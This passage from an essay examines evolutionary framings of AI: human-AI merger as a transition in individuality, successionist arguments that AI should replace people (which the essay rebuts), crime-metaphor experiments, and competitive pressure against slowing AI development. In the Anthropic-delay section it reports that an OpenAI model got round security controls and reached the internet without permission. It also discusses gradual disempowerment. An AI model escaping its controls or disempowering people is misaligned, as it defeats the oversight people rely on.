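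The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg make a more specific proposal about partnership in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, a 2025 PNAS article whose opening paragraphs appear in Bownds (2025). They suggest that people and AI could become so interdependent that selection would act on the two together. They base this on *major transitions in individuality*, events in which things that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole, as when single cells became animals or solitary insects formed colonies.

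Their main precedent is the complex cell, from which all plants and animals descend. It began when two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, merged. The archaeon's descendant became the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes of their own. Neither partner can now live alone, and both pass together to the next generation of cells.

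For such a merger to happen between people and AI, Lewontin's conditions would have to hold for pairs of a person and an AI: the pairs would have to differ, new pairs would have to resemble the pairs they came from, and the differences would have to affect how many new pairs each pair produced. Rainey points out that a law requiring parents to copy the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices would be enough to begin with, without anyone putting AI into human DNA.

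Rainey describes an experiment that shows how an outside rule can turn a loose association into a unit of selection. Researchers grew two strains of bacteria together in 60 small wells. One strain glowed green and the other red, so an equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 least yellow wells and used each of the others to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the surviving mixtures were still yellow. In a comparison group where the researchers chose wells at random, the green strain took over completely because it grew faster. The strains had no tendency to cooperate, and the mixtures lasted only because the researchers kept intervening. Rainey expects that if this kind of selection went on longer, the partners would evolve ways to stay together without help.

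People and AI currently lack most of what the complex cell has.

| Condition | Complex cells | People and AI today |
|---|---|---|
| The partners pass to offspring together | Mitochondria go to both daughter cells when a cell divides | Some children get a parent's old phone or share an account, but most can use any AI |
| New pairs resemble the old ones | Genes of both partners persist for many generations | Developers replace models every few months, for all users at once |
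| Differences between pairs affect reproduction | A cell with faulty mitochondria may die | Plausible, for example through dating and health apps, but unmeasured |
| Neither partner can reproduce alone | True of both | People can, and AI devices can't |

Weak inheritance would be a serious obstacle even if AI did affect how many children people had. Suppose half of all families use one assistant and half use another, and families using the first have 10% more children. If every child inherited the family's assistant, the first assistant's share would rise by 2.4 percentage points in a generation. If only one child in twenty inherited it, and the rest chose without regard to their parents, the share would rise by 0.12 points. A human generation lasts about 25 years, during which an assistant with a new version every six months would go through 50 versions.

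In 2023 Rainey called transitions in individuality between humans and AI "imminently realizable". In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he calls the analysis speculative and distinguishes three possibilities. First, AI might have a lasting influence on human evolution without reproducing, which would not create a new individual. Second, AI systems might form their own lineages and then enter a partnership with people. Third, children might inherit AI from their parents as part of their upbringing, which he considers the clearest candidate for a transition.

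He also describes a version involving businesses that would not require human generations to pass. Companies compete, but they don't usually have offspring. If a company recorded its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, a new company could use a copy, hire its own staff and work much like the old one. Companies with AI would then vary, inherit traits and multiply. Franchises already do some of this with manuals. Of the proposed mergers, this one has the fewest unmet conditions and could be under way within years, although employees, unlike mitochondria, could leave.

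A completed merger between people and AI might not be an equal partnership. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible future in which people supply energy and reproduction while AI serves as the informational hub. Our role would then resemble that of mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria that became part of larger cells. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* points out that having created AI would not protect us, because selection on the whole would not depend on which partner came first. Hochberg is less worried, and says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life. But that stability would be little comfort to people if they lost their freedom by becoming part of the whole.

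Even if a person and an AI formed a single evolutionary individual, they would not necessarily have a single mind. A honeybee colony reproduces as a unit, but its bees still have separate brains. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats what would make a person and an AI one thinking individual as a separate question, which the evolutionary conditions don't answer.

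### Will AI replace people, and should it?

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a New Zealand newspaper printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, who was then a sheep farmer. Butler observed that machines were improving much faster than animals or plants ever had, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs were to people. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he answered the objection that machines can't reproduce. Red clover can't reproduce without bees, he wrote, but nobody says that it has no reproductive system.

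Butler's letter, which was at least partly a joke, ended by calling for war to the death against machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec made much the same forecast in *Mind Children* (1988), describing a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he welcomed it. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that we should give these descendants every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Butler and Moravec drew opposite conclusions about what to do from similar forecasts, so the forecast alone can't have determined either man's conclusion.

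Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly shares Moravec's hopes. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that he heard Page argue with Elon Musk at a party in California. In Tegmark's account, Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for treating some life forms as inferior because they were made of silicon. Page has said little about this in public, so the main evidence for his view is other people's recollections.

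Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that AI, or people augmented by AI, will inevitably take over from people as they are now. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity; researchers will work out how intelligence operates; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. He thought we should be proud of this change, which he saw as a stage in the universe's history when things that replicate give way to things that are designed.

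Sutton's last reason is a more optimistic version of the gorilla problem, and Carlsmith's objections apply to it too. Intelligence has not always brought power, and people can decide how much power to hand over. Sutton's first reason is weaker than it looks, because countries without a common government have agreed to stop making the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as Russell reminded the US Senate. AI would be harder to control because it is worth far more money, but that doesn't make succession inevitable. Sutton's forecast also includes augmented people, so it could come true without anyone being replaced.

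The forecast also does little to support the recommendation. If succession is inevitable, nobody needs to support it. If people can still prevent or delay it, we need a reason other than inevitability to let it happen.

Effective accelerationism, a movement that formed on social media around 2022, bases its argument on physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the movement's founders wrote that it follows the "will of the universe", which they took to favour civilisations that capture and use more energy. They declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Not all accelerationists want AI to take over from humans, however. Andreessen supports the movement, but in his own essay people own and control AI.

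In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume observed that writers on morality moved from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. The successionist argument makes the same move when it concludes that people should make way for AI systems because those systems will outcompete them. It needs another premise, that whatever wins a competition deserves to win, which few people would accept if it were stated explicitly. The bacterium that caused the Black Death killed many people, but no one thinks doctors are wrong to treat plague.

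G. E. Moore attacked a related mistake in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Herbert Spencer had argued that more evolved conduct was better conduct. Moore replied that we can always sensibly ask whether something more evolved is good. If "good" meant "more evolved", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

Some philosophers think that Moore's argument doesn't rule out goodness being a natural property. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, yet people discovered that they name the same substance, and the same might be true of "goodness" and the name of some natural property. But a successionist would still need evidence that this property is evolutionary success, and some biological cases make that hard to defend. Tapeworms, for example, descend from animals that had a gut, and lost it as they adapted to living in the guts of other animals. Evolution also has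 no general tendency to produce intelligence. Most living things are still microbes, and Tierra's parasites succeeded by becoming shorter than their hosts. The rate of energy release is a poor measure of goodness too, since a library releases energy much faster when it burns than when people use it.

None of this shows that succession would be bad. Hume's and Moore's arguments apply equally to anyone who says that people should survive because evolution made us want to. Successionists therefore need moral reasons, and they have some serious ones.

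One argument is that it shouldn't matter what a mind is made of. If an AI system could suffer or enjoy its life, ignoring its interests because it runs on silicon would be a prejudice. This is a sound argument for treating such a system well. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 to object to cruelty towards animals, but people who take animals' interests seriously don't usually conclude that animals should replace humans. An AI's interests would count alongside those of people, who would still have a strong interest in not dying.

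Another reason is the amount of good that AI could bring about. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds might get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. Suppose that the resources for one human life could support 1,000 digital lives, each as good as a human one. If we only add up well-being, the digital lives contain 1,000 times as much. Even if there is only a 1% chance that they are conscious, their expected total is still ten times the human one. Someone who objects has to say that something besides well-being counts, such as rights that existing people have and merely possible minds don't.

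Even on this way of counting, removing people would gain little. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so digital minds able to live in space could leave us the whole planet and give up almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom themselves look for ways in which people and digital minds could both do very well.

Moravec's favourite argument compared intelligent machines to our children. People don't usually think it tragic that their children will outlive them, surpass them and hold different opinions, and our remote biological descendants may be as strange to us as any machine. Hanson uses the point about descendants against people who fear AI's values in particular, and it is a fair challenge to anyone who wants human values to stay fixed for ever. But good parents try to pass on some of their values, and they can expect their children not to take their house while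 they are living in it. Moravec seems to have agreed, since he imagined robot industries paying for a long and comfortable retirement for the human race.

Successionists can also argue that minds like ours won't last without successors. The Sun is slowly growing brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Machines could cross interstellar distances much more easily than people, and could carry our science, music and jokes with them. This is a good reason to build something that could outlast us, but a billion years leaves plenty of time to find out whether it would be conscious. If it were not, the universe might contain advanced machinery and nobody to enjoy it, which Bostrom has compared to a Disneyland without children.

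These reasons support creating AI systems with good lives, sharing resources with them and perhaps one day leaving some decisions to them, but not letting a system take power by force or by accident. Carlsmith similarly warns against AI systems disempowering people who have lost control of them, though he doesn't assume that people should always keep power. A person could accept every moral argument for digital minds and still want to prevent this disempowerment.

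## Do these metaphors change what people decide?

A comparison with evolution can persuade people of a conclusion without giving them a good reason to believe it. Psychologists have tested whether metaphors can persuade people this way, most famously in experiments about crime.

### Beasts and viruses

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, with the same crime figures in both. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and harsher sentences, and reform, such as better schools and more jobs.

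Four further online experiments tested what caused the effect. Experiment 2 used a single metaphor, in the first sentence of the report. In experiment 3, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. In experiments 4 and 5, people chose whether to investigate schools, the economy, the police or prisons. The metaphor came at the start of the report in experiment 4 and at the end in experiment 5.

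| Experiment | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Metaphors throughout (485 people) | 74% | 56% |
| 2. One metaphor, at the start (253) | 71% | 54% |
| 3. Word in a separate task (236) | 64% | 65% |
| 4. Metaphor at the start, choice of subject (178) | 40% | 22% |
| 5. Metaphor at the end, choice of subject (172) | 31% | 36% |

Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next, which would explain why it had no effect when it came at the end of the report. Hardly anyone noticed its influence. In the first experiment, only 3% of the students said the metaphor was the part of the report that mattered most to them, and most of the others pointed to the statistics. Still, answers under the two metaphors differed by 18 percentage points, which suggests most people would have given the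 same kind of answer under either one.

The same researchers had people choose from a list of policies in a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), and reported an effect even on those who could not remember the metaphor. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers repeated that experiment four times, once in the Netherlands and three times in the United States, in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a third crime report, which simply called crime a "problem", and in two experiments they asked for people's views beforehand.

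The researchers found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. The first three had about 250 people each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026. Its participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. The average was 1.05 when crime was called a beast, 1.09 when it was called a virus and 1.10 when it was called a problem. Reading about crime did change people's views. In the Dutch experiment, the average rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 afterwards, whatever the wording. Part of that rise may have come from the questions, since the first asked about the country's ten largest cities and the second about one city where crime was growing fast.

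The reply depended on how to classify one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch schemes. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, had people rate each policy from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). Neighbourhood watch averaged 59 among 35 people in 2011 and 37 among 242 people in 2014. When it was counted as reform, the effect of the metaphor reappeared, both in a new experiment with 526 people and in the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment.

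Recoding an answer after seeing the results makes it easier to find an effect. A second new experiment is better evidence because it left out the disputed policy. It asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and education, and the metaphor again affected their choices. Christmann and Göhring's *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016) also replicated the main effect of the 2011 study. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this study as the only replication and records it as a success, but omits Steen and colleagues' four experiments.

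The effect is probably real but small, since whether it appears can depend on how one of the five policies is classified. In a 2019 meta-analysis of experiments on political metaphors, Britta Brugman, Christian Burgers and Barbara Vis found larger effects when a comparison shaped the whole message than when it rested on individual words. A book that argues at length that AI is a new species might therefore influence readers more than a headline that uses the phrase. But the crime experiments took about five minutes and concerned a city nobody knew, so a board that spends weeks on a decision, with its own figures, may be harder to sway.

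### Metaphors for AI

Research on AI metaphors has often recorded which ones people use. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from the American public and found that they helped predict how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. This does not show that the metaphors caused the trust, because someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief.

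Researchers can test whether a metaphor changes people's decisions by assigning the metaphor themselves. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues asked people to plan a trip with a chatbot, which they compared to a toddler for some users and to a trained professional for others. In both cases, people secretly wrote the chatbot's replies. After using it, people who had expected less competence rated the chatbot as more usable and were keener to use it again. The metaphor changed their judgement by changing what they compared the chatbot with. Metaphors may affect support for a law differently from judgements about a product. Researchers could test this by describing the same AI incident to some people as the escape of an invasive species and to others as a product fault, then asking both groups which rules they support.

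Maas (2023), in *AI is Like…*, reviews the role of metaphors in AI policy. He identifies five stages at which they can matter, from a technology's invention, through research on its effects and the setting of the regulatory agenda, to laws and court rulings. He also collects 55 analogies for AI and, as Making Science Public (2025) explains, sorts them into five categories by the aspect of AI they emphasise. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives some of his examples, such as "critical strategic asset" and "our creation". Maas thinks that none of these terms is strictly right or wrong, but that policymakers should choose carefully because the choice could determine what the policy looks like.

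The list of 55 analogies shows that people use them, but not that the analogies change decisions. A politician who calls AI a strategic asset may have already wanted export controls and found the phrase handy. Maas's examples from internet law come closer to showing influence, because a court that accepts an analogy may have to accept its legal consequences. In 2003, California's Supreme Court considered whether a former Intel employee had trespassed by sending mass e-mails to the company's staff. If a server was like land, an intruder could be liable without doing any damage. The majority rejected that comparison and ruled for the employee because his messages had not harmed Intel's computers. The analogy mattered to the case but did not settle it, since the judges heard the same arguments and split four to three.

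### The argument that nobody can slow down

People most often conclude from talk of selection that competition weeds out cautious companies, so nobody can choose to slow down. The strongest form of this argument doesn't assume that anyone is reckless. Suppose several developers are a few months apart and careful testing takes time. Customers and investors favour whoever has the best model, so a company that slows down earns less, buys fewer chips and loses researchers, until its caution affects only a small part of the industry. Less careful companies then lead, and the slowdown has made nobody safer. Managers expect this, so even those who would like to slow down carry on. Unlike Alchian's theory of the firm, this argument works even if no unprofitable companies disappear.

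Many people in the industry accept much of this argument. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together. Fudan University summarises a report that similarly argues that a single laboratory slowing down alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, applies biologists' distinction between individual and group selection to one executive's call for a slowdown.

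Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a comparison from game theory instead. The table gives invented payoffs for one company, whose rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Racing earns the company one point more than slowing down, whatever its rival does. If both companies reason this way, both race and get 2 points, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

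Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from companies to whole institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI does this work more cheaply, organisations that keep people in important roles will tend to lose to competitors that don't. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, would have less reason to listen to voters. People could lose control of their institutions this way even if no AI system tried to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues do not call this inevitable, and they propose ways to monitor and limit it.

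These arguments give good reasons to expect pressure against caution, but whether it leaves any room for choice depends on its strength. Suppose cautious and incautious companies start with half the market each. If the incautious companies' sales grow by 1% a year relative to the others', the cautious share takes about 220 years to fall to 10%. At 10% a year it takes about 23 years, and at 50% just over five. If the most important decisions about AI fall within the next few years, only very strong pressure could remove the cautious companies in time. Fear of falling behind can make companies less cautious much sooner, but managers can misjudge how far behind they would fall.

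### Anthropic's six-week delay

A recent decision provides a partial test. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after one of its models got round security controls and reached the internet without permission.

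Both delays show that competition does not make it impossible to slow down. Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days when it announced its delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, and that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

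Anthropic's slack is much harder to estimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead and the delay set it back by the full six weeks, it would lose about half its lead.

The true setback may be far smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic did not stop its research and can use the six weeks to improve its methods, so the later training run may produce a better model than the earlier one would have. A three-day setback would use up about 3% of a three-month lead.

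But the AI Futures Project estimated when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not what Anthropic will lose. A model that goes on sale six weeks late could lose the company customers even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Anthropic could also have lost almost nothing by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. OpenAI's earlier delay may also have reduced what Anthropic stood to lose, and a company in fifth place might not have been able to make the same choice.

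The case shows that at least one leading company could slow down a little without an incident to force it, but the longest delay it could have managed might be anything from a few days to several months. A longer delay would provide better evidence, as would comparing Anthropic's sales, staff departures and standing against its rivals before and after this delay.

Slack also matters less if making AI safe would take far more time than any company could spare. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The claim that no company can slow down alone may well be true for delays that long.

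Smaller measures can add up if companies repeat them. Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. He describes all these figures as highly uncertain.

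A company may also keep developing AI because it wants to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Competition, especially from authoritarian states, might make a pause infeasible. He thinks it undesirable partly because of AI's benefits, which would be a reason to continue even without rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Blaming selection for all such decisions would hide the ones that executives made freely. Penrose made a similar complaint about describing the growth of firms as natural.

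### People can change the pressures

Laws, liability for damage and customers' preferences are among the selection pressures on companies, and people can change all of them, just as they could restrict the copying of AI systems. The argument from competition usually treats the pressures on companies as fixed.

In the earlier table, a company gains one point by racing. A two-point penalty for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. The company would get 3 for slowing down instead of 2 for racing if its rival slowed down, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival raced. The penalty would still work if regulators caught only some offenders, as long as they caught more than half. A ten-point penalty would work if they caught more than one in ten.

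Voluntary commitments lack such a penalty. Amodei has invited outside evaluators into Anthropic and compared them to bank regulators. Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed earlier temporary slowdowns but told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Amodei now supports laws that would require testing and let the government block dangerous models. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which would make carelessness more expensive. Lotz notes that American states have so far led on regulation.

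Employees exert pressure too. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei accepted that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom", but he thinks companies can also race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is his account of his own company, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could mislead other companies about what recruits value. He also objects that a company has to keep building more powerful models to lead such a race, which encourages its rivals to do the same.

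Governments also compete, so a country may hesitate to restrain its own companies if it expects other countries not to restrain theirs. That is why the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want an international effort, and why verification matters so much to them and to Adler.

The language of selection could do the most harm by changing what companies expect their rivals to do. Suppose racing alone is dangerous enough to be worth only 2.5 points instead of 4, while the other payoffs stay the same. A company should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so, and race otherwise. Two companies that both expected caution would slow down and get 3 points each. If their managers were convinced that evolution leaves no room for caution, both companies would race and get 2 points each, and each would take the other's racing as proof that its managers were right.
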